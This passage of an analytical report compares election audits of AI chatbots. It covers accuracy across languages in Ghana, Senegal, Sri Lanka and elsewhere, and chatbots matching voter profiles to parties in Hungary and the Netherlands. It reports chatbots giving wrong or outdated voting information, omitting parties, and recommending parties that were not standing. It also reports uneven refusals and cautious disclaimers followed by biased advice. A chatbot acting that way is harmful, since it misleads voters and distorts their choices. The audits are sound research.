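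The Akan results suggest that the amount of available text is only part of the explanation. Claude got nine answers right in Akan and ChatGPT got two, although their developers could draw on the same public Akan text. The developers may have collected different amounts of it or trained their models differently.

With only eleven answers per chatbot in each language, some of the differences could be chance. If Claude were equally accurate in English and Akan, a gap of three or more answers would still appear about one time in three. If ChatGPT were equally accurate in English and Ga, a gap as wide as the one observed would appear about one time in a thousand. Both estimates treat the questions as independent, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently when asked again. The audit is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT did worse in Ga than in English, but weak evidence that Claude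 did better in Akan.

### Senegal

The gap between languages was much smaller in Senegal. AfricTivistes, a pan-African civil society group, and Democracy Reporting International asked five chatbots fourteen questions in French and Wolof about the parliamentary election of 17 November 2024. According to AfricTivistes' *AI Continues to Disinform Users on Electoral Questions*, 21.4% of the 140 responses were correct. In another 28.6%, the chatbots did not attempt an answer, mostly because Gemini refused 93% of its questions.

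About 29 of the 70 answers in French (41%) were partly or completely wrong, compared with about 33 of 70 in Wolof (47%). The published results don't break down correct answers, refusals and off-topic replies by language, so the chatbots may still have been right more often in French.

French is Senegal's official language, and an enormous amount of text is written in it. If a shortage of Wolof text had been the main problem, the chatbots should have made far fewer mistakes in French. The results fit better with the chatbots lacking current information about the election, or failing to find it.

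It isn't clear when the test took place. AfricTivistes' *AI in Elections and the challenge to information integrity* (2025) dates it to October 2024, before the vote, while the group's *AI and Elections* (2025) and *Bots Do Lie* (2025) date it to April 2025, five months after. According to the published slides, the questions were asked before the election, which supports the October date. The date matters because by April the chatbots could have drawn on months of election coverage.

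The group's written summaries also don't match its figures. They rank ChatGPT-4o mini last, but it gave as many correct answers as Claude (six of 28) and fewer incorrect ones. Copilot, which the summaries criticise, gave the most correct answers (nine of 28).

### Sri Lanka

In Sri Lanka the local languages did about as well as English. For Democracy Reporting International's *Biased by Design?* (2025), researchers tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and DeepSeek from 4 to 7 April 2025, before the country's first local elections in almost seven years. They asked 18 questions in English, Sinhala and Tamil, of which 16 concerned the election and two asked which party to vote for. These are the results for the 16 election questions, converted from percentages into numbers of answers:

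| Language | Correct | Partly correct | False or misleading | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala | 46 | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| English | 44 | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| Tamil | 41 | 9 | 14 | 0 |

The chatbots were right 71.9% of the time in Sinhala, 68.8% in English and 64.1% in Tamil. The Sinhala and Tamil scores differ by only five answers out of 64, a gap that would appear about one time in three even if the chatbots were equally accurate in both languages. Democracy Reporting International nonetheless concludes that the languages are clearly unequal.

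One mistake may account for most of the gap. In Tamil, all four chatbots told voters they could register at a regional office, which was not possible for these elections. The graders marked those four answers partly correct.

Sinhala's lead over English is even less secure, because it amounts to two answers and ChatGPT refused two of the English questions. Excluding refusals, the chatbots were right 71.0% of the time in English, almost the same as in Sinhala. Accuracy differed more between chatbots than between languages, with Gemini right 77.1% of the time and DeepSeek 56.2%.

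Language size doesn't predict these results. Tamil has far more digital text than Sinhala because tens of millions of people in India speak it, but much of that text is about India. Most Sinhala text comes from Sri Lanka, so a question in Sinhala may be more likely to lead a chatbot to relevant pages, though the audit didn't test this explanation.

*Are Chatbots misinforming us about the European Elections?* (2024), an audit by Democracy Reporting International, tested four chatbots with ten questions in each of ten languages. When asked in Turkish about the European Parliament election, the chatbots often mixed in information about elections in Turkey. Their answers were worst in Turkish and Portuguese, even though Lithuanian has the fewest speakers of the ten languages. However, the questions in each language concerned a different country's rules, so the audit can't separate the effect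 of the language from that of the country.

When asked who the main candidates were in the Sri Lankan election, all four chatbots gave wrong or outdated answers, often naming candidates from the previous year's presidential and parliamentary elections. The election commission had not yet put an up-to-date candidate list on its website. Thin documentation plausibly caused these errors, but only recent information was missing, and it was missing in every language.

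### The two Sri Lankan party questions

The two questions about parties asked which one someone should vote for if they were concerned about workers' rights, and which if they were concerned about the rights of sexual minorities. Four chatbots answered both questions, giving eight answers per language. The graders judged four of the answers biased in English, three in Tamil and one in Sinhala. All four biased English answers came from Copilot and DeepSeek, so the high English figure may reflect those two chatbots more than the language.

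Copilot was the most biased overall, with four of its six answers judged partisan. It often explained the positions of the mainstream parties and left out smaller ones that the graders considered relevant. We would expect this kind of omission if little had been written about the smaller parties. But Democracy Reporting International also found that Copilot left out the positions of Die Linke, a German party with seats in parliament and extensive press coverage, so the omissions may instead result from Copilot's short answers.

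The audit graded answers for bias, not accuracy. Gemini got a perfect score by describing no party's position and telling voters to compare the parties' policies themselves. A voter would learn less about the small parties from Gemini than from an answer that left out only some of them. In Sinhala, Copilot suggested the Sri Lanka Workers' People's Front to a voter concerned about workers' rights. The audit doesn't report whether Copilot described that party correctly, so it can't show whether misattribution is more common in one of the three languages than in the others.

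### Gaps between well-documented languages

Accuracy can also drop from one language to another even when both have plenty of text. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, by De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six chatbots on voting rules in ten American states, in English and Spanish. The institute researches extremism and disinformation. The team collected the answers in June 2026 with web search available, and published the results that September. The main test produced 900 answers in each language, many more than the audits in Ghana, Senegal and Sri Lanka.

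In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. About two-thirds of the decline came from answers that got the main point right but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. Outdated or wrong answers also rose, from 12% to 18%. Every chatbot did worse in Spanish. GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 64% to 40%.

The elections and questions were the same in both languages, so the difference is unlikely to come from a lack of information about the elections. One possible cause is that the chatbots did not always search the web. Only a third of the answers that cited no source were complete, and among the Spanish answers that cited no source, fewer than one in ten were. Another possible cause is that little of the vast amount written in Spanish may cover details such as Minnesota's rules for absentee ballots.

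The gap between English and Spanish almost disappeared when the researchers asked leading questions based on false or misleading claims about elections. The chatbots rejected the claims in 91% of cases in English and 89% in Spanish. Many of the claims concerned well-known controversies that journalists had already checked, so a chatbot could probably find a published rebuttal.

Search was also the main weakness in a larger test of news questions. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages, based on BBC stories published the same day. Six chatbots answered all of them. They were right 79% of the time in Hindi and between 89% and 91% in the other five languages. When answering in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Across all languages,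 over 70% of errors came from finding the wrong source or none.

The French questions in that test came from the BBC's African service, and the chatbots answered them about as well as the American questions in English. So the poor French results in Senegal don't mean chatbots always fail on African news in French. The comparison is loose because the news test used newer models, a prominent source and multiple-choice questions. On a smaller set of questions, removing the answer choices lowered accuracy by 16 to 17% on average.

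In *The Dark Side of LLM-Powered Chatbots*, Kuai, Brantner and colleagues (2024) asked Copilot about Taiwan's January 2024 presidential election in five languages. They used the same four prompts in each language, including one about the candidates' views on relations with China. Almost half of the 200 answers contained factual errors. Answers in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan, were wrong most often, and those in German least often.

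A lack of text can't easily explain that result, since Taiwanese newspapers cover Taiwan's elections in great detail in Traditional Chinese. Copilot sometimes introduced mistakes that were not in the pages it linked to. The researchers also ran every search from Sweden, which may have favoured European sources, so a voter in Taiwan might have seen better results.

### How refusals change the scores

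Some audits count a refusal as a failure, some count it as a safe answer, and others exclude it. In Senegal, Gemini answered two of its 28 questions and got both right, so its accuracy was 7% if refusals count as failures and 100% if they are excluded. Democracy Reporting International prefers a refusal to a wrong answer, because a voter who gets no answer will look elsewhere. In its European audit, it even graded vague answers as acceptable if they contained no errors.

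Chatbots refuse to answer more often in some languages than in others, which affects comparisons between languages. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) asked Copilot 100 questions about the 2024 European and American elections, twice in each of ten languages. They measured how often its safeguards blocked an answer, not whether the answers were correct. On the European election, Copilot refused 93% of the questions in English and 23% in Greek. On the American election, it refused 96% in English and 20% in German.

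Refusal rates like these can create a language gap even when a model has learned the same facts in both languages. Because Copilot gave so few answers in English, English will look safer than Greek in an audit that counts wrong answers, but worse in one that counts correct answers. Copilot refused less often in German than in Polish, so the rates don't simply follow the size of the language.

Companies can also change refusal rates quickly. When Stanusch and colleagues repeated part of the test three months later, Copilot's refusals had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. Gemini refused most questions in Ghana in late 2024 but none in Sri Lanka the following April. Any ranking of languages based on these chatbots could therefore change within months, even if the chatbots still had the same information about the elections.

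Grading is uncertain even when the chatbot answers. Kuai and colleagues found high agreement between their graders, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8 for every measure. De la Fuente and colleagues had analysts re-check a sample of 300 answers for consistency, then review another 300 from the questions on which the English and Spanish grades differed most. The Ghanaian and Sri Lankan audits report no such checks. If the Tamil grader was slightly stricter than the Sinhala one, that alone could explain a gap of five answers.

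### Improvement since 2024

The chatbots in the Ghanaian and Sri Lankan audits date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Researchers have measured some improvement, at least in English. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and the AI answers in Google search on common questions from American voters. It found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's in September and October 2025, and none in either in January and February 2026.

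The first round covered three questions about six states, while the second covered a wider set of questions about three states. During the second round, Google began replacing many of its written answers with lists of links, which contain no statements that could be wrong. Google's change can't explain ChatGPT's improvement, though.

Other tests from 2026 found more errors. In English, de la Fuente and colleagues judged 12% of answers wrong or outdated, but they had deliberately chosen states with recent rule changes and election disputes. Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Since the error rates of 0%, 12% and 36% come from the same year, much of the difference is probably due to how the tests chose questions and graded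 answers. For the same reason, the higher scores in Sri Lanka than in Ghana don't show that chatbots know more about Sri Lankan elections.

Improvement in English may not carry over to Ga or Wolof, and fewer factual errors do not necessarily mean fewer omissions. In the second round of the States United study, ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. The lists from ChatGPT and Google's written answers were incomplete every time for Arizona, which had at least nine candidates, and 44.4% of the time for Pennsylvania. The American press covers these races closely, but chatbots can still leave out candidates, especially when the field is large and still changing.

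## Chatbots asked which party to vote for

Voters can't check a chatbot's advice about which party to choose the way they can check its list of candidates against the ballot paper. Researchers can test this advice by taking one party's recorded answers from a voting advice application, presenting them to a chatbot as a user's own opinions, and asking which party the user should vote for. The right answer is the party that gave those answers.

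This matching test reverses the name-only question by giving the chatbot the positions and asking for the party's name. It is an omission if the chatbot never mentions the right party, and a form of misattribution if it calls another party the best match.

A voting advice application makes the same comparison by counting:

agreement with a party = statements answered the same way / all statements

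Suppose a user gives the same answers as party A to 30 statements. If party B shares 24 of those answers and party C shares 12, the user agrees 80% with B and 40% with C. A match rate counts a recommendation of B or C as equally wrong, although B would suit the user much better. A party with unusual views is also easier to recognise than one with views similar to other parties', regardless of how much has been written about either.

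### Hungary in 2026

The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a campaign group in Berlin, ran a matching test before Hungary's parliamentary election of 12 April 2026. Viktor Orbán's Fidesz had governed for sixteen years, and its main challenger was Péter Magyar's Tisza. Liberties published early results five days before the vote in *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026).

The researchers built five profiles, one for each party with a national list, from a draft questionnaire by the Hungarian voting advice application Voksmonitor. On 23 and 24 March they gave the profiles to the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, using a Hungarian IP address and a new session each time. One prompt asked whom to vote for, and the other asked for a percentage match with each party. Each chatbot received each combination of profile and prompt ten times. Two researchers independently coded the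 resulting 200 answers. Voksmonitor had not yet released its tool, so the chatbots could not have looked up the matches there.

The April report covers the Fidesz and Tisza profiles. These are the results when the user asked whom to vote for, out of ten answers each:

| Chatbot and profile | Right party as best match | Mentioned Tisza | Included parties not standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Fidesz views | 5 | 1 | 9 |
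| ChatGPT, Tisza views | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini, Fidesz views | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Gemini, Tisza views | 1 | 7 | 10 |

Together, the chatbots recognised the Fidesz profile in 15 of 20 answers and the Tisza profile in 1 of 20. Someone picking at random from the five parties would have chosen Tisza about four times in 20.

ChatGPT mostly left Tisza out of its answers to the Tisza profile. In half of them it named the Democratic Coalition (DK), a small opposition party, as the closest match, and it also suggested Momentum, which was not standing in the election. Gemini mentioned Tisza in seven answers but put it first in only one, so it could produce the party's name but did not reliably match the profile's views to it.

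Running one profile ten times shows how consistently a chatbot responds to that profile. It is weaker evidence of how the chatbot would treat real Tisza voters, few of whom agree with the party on everything. If ChatGPT were equally likely to recognise both profiles, a gap as wide as five answers to none would still appear about one time in thirty. Under the same assumption for Gemini, a gap as wide as its ten to one would appear less than one time in a thousand.

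The requests for percentages show the omission even more clearly. Political Capital, a Hungarian research institute, gives the parties' shares of the domestic list vote, which the table sets beside how often each chatbot gave the party a score:

| Party | Share of the list vote | Scored by ChatGPT | Scored by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tisza | 55.8% | 0% | 90% |
| Fidesz | 36.3% | 90% | 95% |
| Mi Hazánk (radical right) | 5.9% | 70% | 45% |
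| DK | under 5% | 90% | 100% |
| MKKP (satirical) | under 5% | 5% | 40% |

ChatGPT declined to give any percentages in 10% of cases. In the rest, it gave a percentage to at least one party that was not standing, but never to the party that won the election. Gemini gave a percentage every time to Momentum, which was not on the ballot, and DK was the only party on the ballot that it included as often. The other three parties won 98% of the vote, so DK and MKKP can have won only about 2% between them.

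The scores were also unstable. For the same Fidesz profile, ChatGPT once put the match with the Hungarian Socialist Party (MSZP) at 25–35% and another time at 60–70%. That difference is too large to come from counting the same answers twice.

Gemini sometimes placed almost every opposition party at the same distance from the Fidesz profile. Liberties treats this as a sign that Gemini ignored large differences between the opposition parties, which would be compression, but parties can agree with Fidesz equally often and still disagree with each other. For example, a left-wing party and a radical-right party might each share a different half of Fidesz's answers. The April report did not compare Gemini's percentages with Voksmonitor's, so it can't show how much of the similarity was wrong.

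Liberties published its later study on 21 July, according to MLex's *ChatGPT, Gemini need stronger electoral prompt safeguards, EU campaigners say* (2026). Simon, in Liberties' own summary, *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, also reports that the chatbots usually recognised Fidesz profiles and often misclassified or ignored Tisza ones. News coverage of the study gives one slightly different figure. GMX's *AI chatbots give 'inaccurate and unreliable' voting advice* reports that ChatGPT failed to recommend Tisza in 90% of cases, and Marton (2026), in *Ga ChatGPT valgvinnerens politikk*, says it identified the party in at most one attempt in ten, whereas the April report says it never did. The difference may come from a single answer that the researchers coded differently, and it doesn't change the result.

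GMX reports that 96% of the answers in the July study mentioned parties that were not standing. Not all of these mentions would mislead a voter. Gemini mentioned such parties only in passing when given Fidesz views, but devoted a significant part of its analysis to them when given Tisza views.

### Why the chatbots missed the largest party

A shortage of Hungarian text can't explain why Fidesz did so much better than Tisza, because the country, the language and the chatbots were the same for both profiles. Nor can party size, because Tisza, the party the chatbots missed, was about to win.

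Recency is a better explanation. Tisza became a major party only in 2024. In *Orbán Viktor felé terelte a magyarokat a mesterséges intelligencia*, a commentary in the newspaper *Népszava*, Rónay (2026) points out that models could learn about Fidesz from some fifteen years of government statements, press articles and analysis, but had much less material on Tisza. The absent parties fit this explanation. Momentum and the Socialists both belonged to the opposition alliance at the previous election, in 2022, so the chatbots were describing an earlier party system.

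By March 2026 the Hungarian press had been writing about Tisza for two years, so the shortage of material about the party would have been in the models' training text, and web search could have made up for it. But a user who lists opinions without naming a party gives a search engine little to look for, and a query built from those opinions might return old articles about any opposition party.

A second test suggests that the chatbots did better when the question led them to the right party. EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, tested four chatbots on the parties' campaign claims in the days before the vote. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each made a mistake in one response about Tisza's claims, while Copilot made mistakes in five. The two tests are only loosely comparable, because judging a claim is a different task from matching a voter to a party.

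Another possible explanation is that Tisza is harder to tell apart from other parties than Fidesz is. Fidesz was the governing party and may have had more distinctive positions than any other party on the ballot. Tisza and DK were both in opposition, and if they gave similar answers to Voksmonitor's questions, even a chatbot with good information on both could confuse them. The DK profile would help separate this explanation from Tisza's newness. If a chatbot readily identifies DK, similarity alone is unlikely to explain why it misses Tisza. If it confuses DK with similar parties just as often, Tisza's newness may matter less than it seems to.

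Political bias is a third possible explanation. *2026 Hungarian Elections and AI* (Arning, 2026) notes that clear voting advice appeared only when the views matched Fidesz, which in practice favoured the ruling party. Arning finds no sign that anyone intended this and leaves open whether the cause was more limited information about the other parties. A general rule against political advice would not produce the pattern, because it should affect Fidesz and DK as well as Tisza.

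In Hungary, a wrong match could matter more than the difference in policy between the parties. A party needs 5% of the vote to enter parliament from a national list, and polls consistently put DK below that. A Tisza supporter who voted for DK on ChatGPT's advice might have helped nobody into parliament, even though the two parties had similar views. Liberties criticises both chatbots for rarely mentioning such considerations, although ordinary voting advice applications that only count agreements have the same limitation.

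### The Netherlands in 2025

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ran a similar test before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025. It compared four well-known chatbots with two established voting advice applications, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. Its *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots' first choice was either the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats, in over 56% of cases. For one chatbot the share was above 80%.

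According to the authority's statement, which the trade magazine Security Management also published, four other parties came first much less often: the liberal D66 and VVD, the Socialist Party and the Party for the Animals. The farmers' party BBB, the Christian Democrats (CDA), the orthodox Protestant SGP and DENK, which campaigns for minority rights, almost never did. According to the University of Amsterdam (2025), this held even when the user's positions matched one of those parties perfectly.

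How far 56% is from the correct share depends on the mix of voters in the test. If the test had included the same number of voter profiles for each of these ten parties, accurate advice would have put the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in 20% of cases. With more parties, equally represented, the correct share would be lower.

A lack of written material about the parties doesn't explain the Dutch result well. The CDA has led several governments since the 1980s, the VVD supplied the prime minister from 2010 to 2024, and the SGP is more than a century old, so models have had plenty of text about all three to learn from.

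Party size partly explains which parties came first most often. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA were the two largest groups in the outgoing parliament, with 37 and 25 of its 150 seats, while the CDA had five and the SGP and DENK three each. But the VVD had 24 seats, only one fewer than GroenLinks-PvdA, and came first much less often. D66, which won the election, had nine seats beforehand.

The parties' positions may matter more. Firstpost's *Don't let AI chatbots tell you how to vote* (2025) quotes the authority's finding that the chatbots gave a "highly distorted and polarised image" of Dutch politics. TRT World's *AI chatbots 'unreliable and biased' in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog* adds that they tended to send people to the left or to the far right. A chatbot could do this even if it placed every party correctly. Suppose five parties stand at 1, 4, 5, 6 and 9 on a left-right scale,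 and the parties at 1 and 9 are the best known on their sides. If the chatbot decides only whether a user leans left or right and then names the best-known party on that side, it will send a user at 4 to the party at 1 and a user at 6 to the party at 9. This exaggerates the users' views and leaves out the parties in the middle.

The Dutch result is also evidence against a general preference for governing parties. The VVD and BBB were running the caretaker government at the time, and the chatbots seldom or almost never put them first. The authority attributes the bias to how chatbots work rather than to anyone's intention.

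### Did Hungary do worse?

The published results don't allow a direct comparison, because the two tests report different things. The Hungarian one gives match rates for two profiles, and the Dutch one gives the share of first places that went to two parties. They also differ in other ways:

| | Netherlands | Hungary |
|---|---|---|
| Date of test | Before the October 2025 election | March 2026 |
| Chatbots | 4 | 2 |
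| Parties the chatbots favoured | PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA | Fidesz, and DK in ChatGPT's answers |
| Parties they missed | Mostly small or centrist | The largest, and new |

A chatbot has more wrong parties to choose from in the Netherlands, where some fifteen parties win seats, than in Hungary, where five had national lists. A lower match rate for the Netherlands would therefore not show that the chatbots had learned less about Dutch parties than about Hungarian ones.

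In both countries, a few parties took most of the places, whatever the user believed. In Hungary these were long-prominent parties, and in the Netherlands they were the largest on the left and on the far right. Chatbots can leave out a small party in a well-documented country or the biggest party in a less-documented one, so neither a party's size nor its country is enough to predict whether a chatbot will miss it.

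Danish has fewer speakers than either country's language, but Denmark's parties are well documented. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that all of the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for. In Germany, as described earlier, Gemini recommended the AfD to nearly twice as many respondents as said they had voted for it. These results suggest that failures like the Hungarian one are not limited to less-documented countries.

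A fairer comparison would give the same chatbots a profile for every party in both countries in the same week. The researchers would report each party's match rate and how closely its nearest rival agrees with it. Including one new party and one old party of similar size in each country would show how much of the error comes from a party being new.

Local elections also allow a comparison between well-documented and poorly documented parties within one country. Journalists write far less about a party on a Dutch town council than about one in the national parliament. In February 2026, before the municipal elections, the broadcaster RTV Utrecht reported that an AI voting tool had recommended parties that were not standing. The Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, published a minister's written answer that cites this report and complaints about such tools from parties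 in Gouda and Leiden. These are press reports about individual tools, and nobody ran the same tools on national parties for comparison. But they show that the error seen in Hungary also occurs in a country with a well-documented national party system.

### Rules that differ by country

The voter's country also affects what a chatbot may say about parties. The European Union's AI Act treats systems used to influence how people vote as high-risk and sets stricter requirements for them. It is less clear whether this covers a general chatbot that gives voting advice only when a user asks. In the same written answer from the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch minister says national law does not yet provide enough means to regulate chatbots used as voting aids. The minister adds that the companies themselves must prevent bias and that the European AI Office already supervises them on this.

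Liberties wants the European Commission to act under a second law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms and search engines to assess risks to elections. The group argues that ChatGPT and Gemini should count as very large search engines. Simon concedes that the chatbots don't fit the category neatly, because they write a personal answer instead of listing pages.

Neither law sets a minimum match rate for chatbots, and neither is meant to protect voters outside the EU. A company could therefore satisfy European regulators without testing its chatbot on any party in Malawi.

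Brazil went further for its 2026 elections and banned chatbots from recommending or ranking candidates. The ban on ranking matters because, in the Hungarian results, ChatGPT and Gemini often said they could not tell anyone how to vote, then gave a detailed analysis that favoured particular parties. A ban on recommendations alone would still allow that analysis, whereas a ban on ranking clearly covers a list of percentage matches. It is less clear whether the Brazilian rule covers a chatbot that describes two candidates at length and omits a third, which can also steer a voter.

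The companies' own restrictions are less predictable than a law, since refusal rates shifted in the election audits. In the Hungarian test, Gemini gave an explicit recommendation for one party's profile but not for the other's. A voter can't tell from a refusal whether the company has a policy, the software failed to recognise the question, or the model lacks the information.

### Refusing or grounding

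Refusing all questions about which party to choose would have prevented the errors in both countries. Liberties, which takes a similar position, argues that companies should not offer personal voting advice unless it is accurate, consistent and open to scrutiny, and that chatbots should direct users to official election sites or trusted voting advice applications.

How much a refusal harms voters depends on what other sources they have. Dutch voters can use Kieskompas or StemWijzer, and Hungarian voters can use Voksmonitor, where they can inspect the parties' answers and the method of counting. In a country with no such tool and little independent press, a refusal may leave voters with the parties' own advertising. But a chatbot's mistakes are also harder to detect there, because voters have little to check them against and researchers have no recorded party answers from which to build a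 matching test. A bad answer may therefore do more damage there than in the Netherlands, so the lack of other sources does not by itself show that a chatbot should answer.

The half-refusals in Hungary opened cautiously and then gave unreliable advice. Liberties and Rónay both suggest that the caution may have made the advice more believable. That is plausible, but the study recorded only the chatbots' answers, not users' reactions.

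Rónay proposes that chatbots could summarise party programmes and compare past promises, where a reader can check the source, but should not choose a party for anyone. A voter who wants to know where a party stands on one issue would keep most of the benefit. The chatbot would still need to include the right parties and have accurate information to summarise.

Grounding can help with both, though the two need different documents. A current list of the parties on the ballot would stop a chatbot from suggesting parties that are not standing and make it less likely to omit one that is. Election authorities have to draw up such a list even in countries where nobody codes manifestos, although, as in Sri Lanka, they may not put it online in time. The list would have given ChatGPT Tisza's name but not its positions, and Gemini's results show that having the name is not enough.

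The system needs the parties' positions, and the best source is a voting advice application's own data. Software can then count exactly how often the user and each party agree, so the percentages would no longer change from one attempt to the next, and the chatbot only has to explain the result. Party programmes are the next best source, but the chatbot would have to work out from the text how the party would answer each question.

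Many parties, including many in the Middle East, publish neither. A chatbot that answers only from party documents would have little to report about such a party, and might give most of its space to rivals with better websites. It could at least name the party and state that it has no reliable record of the party's position, so that voters know the party is on the ballot. For voters to learn what the party stands for, someone would need to ask it and publish the answers, as Voksmonitor does in Hungary.
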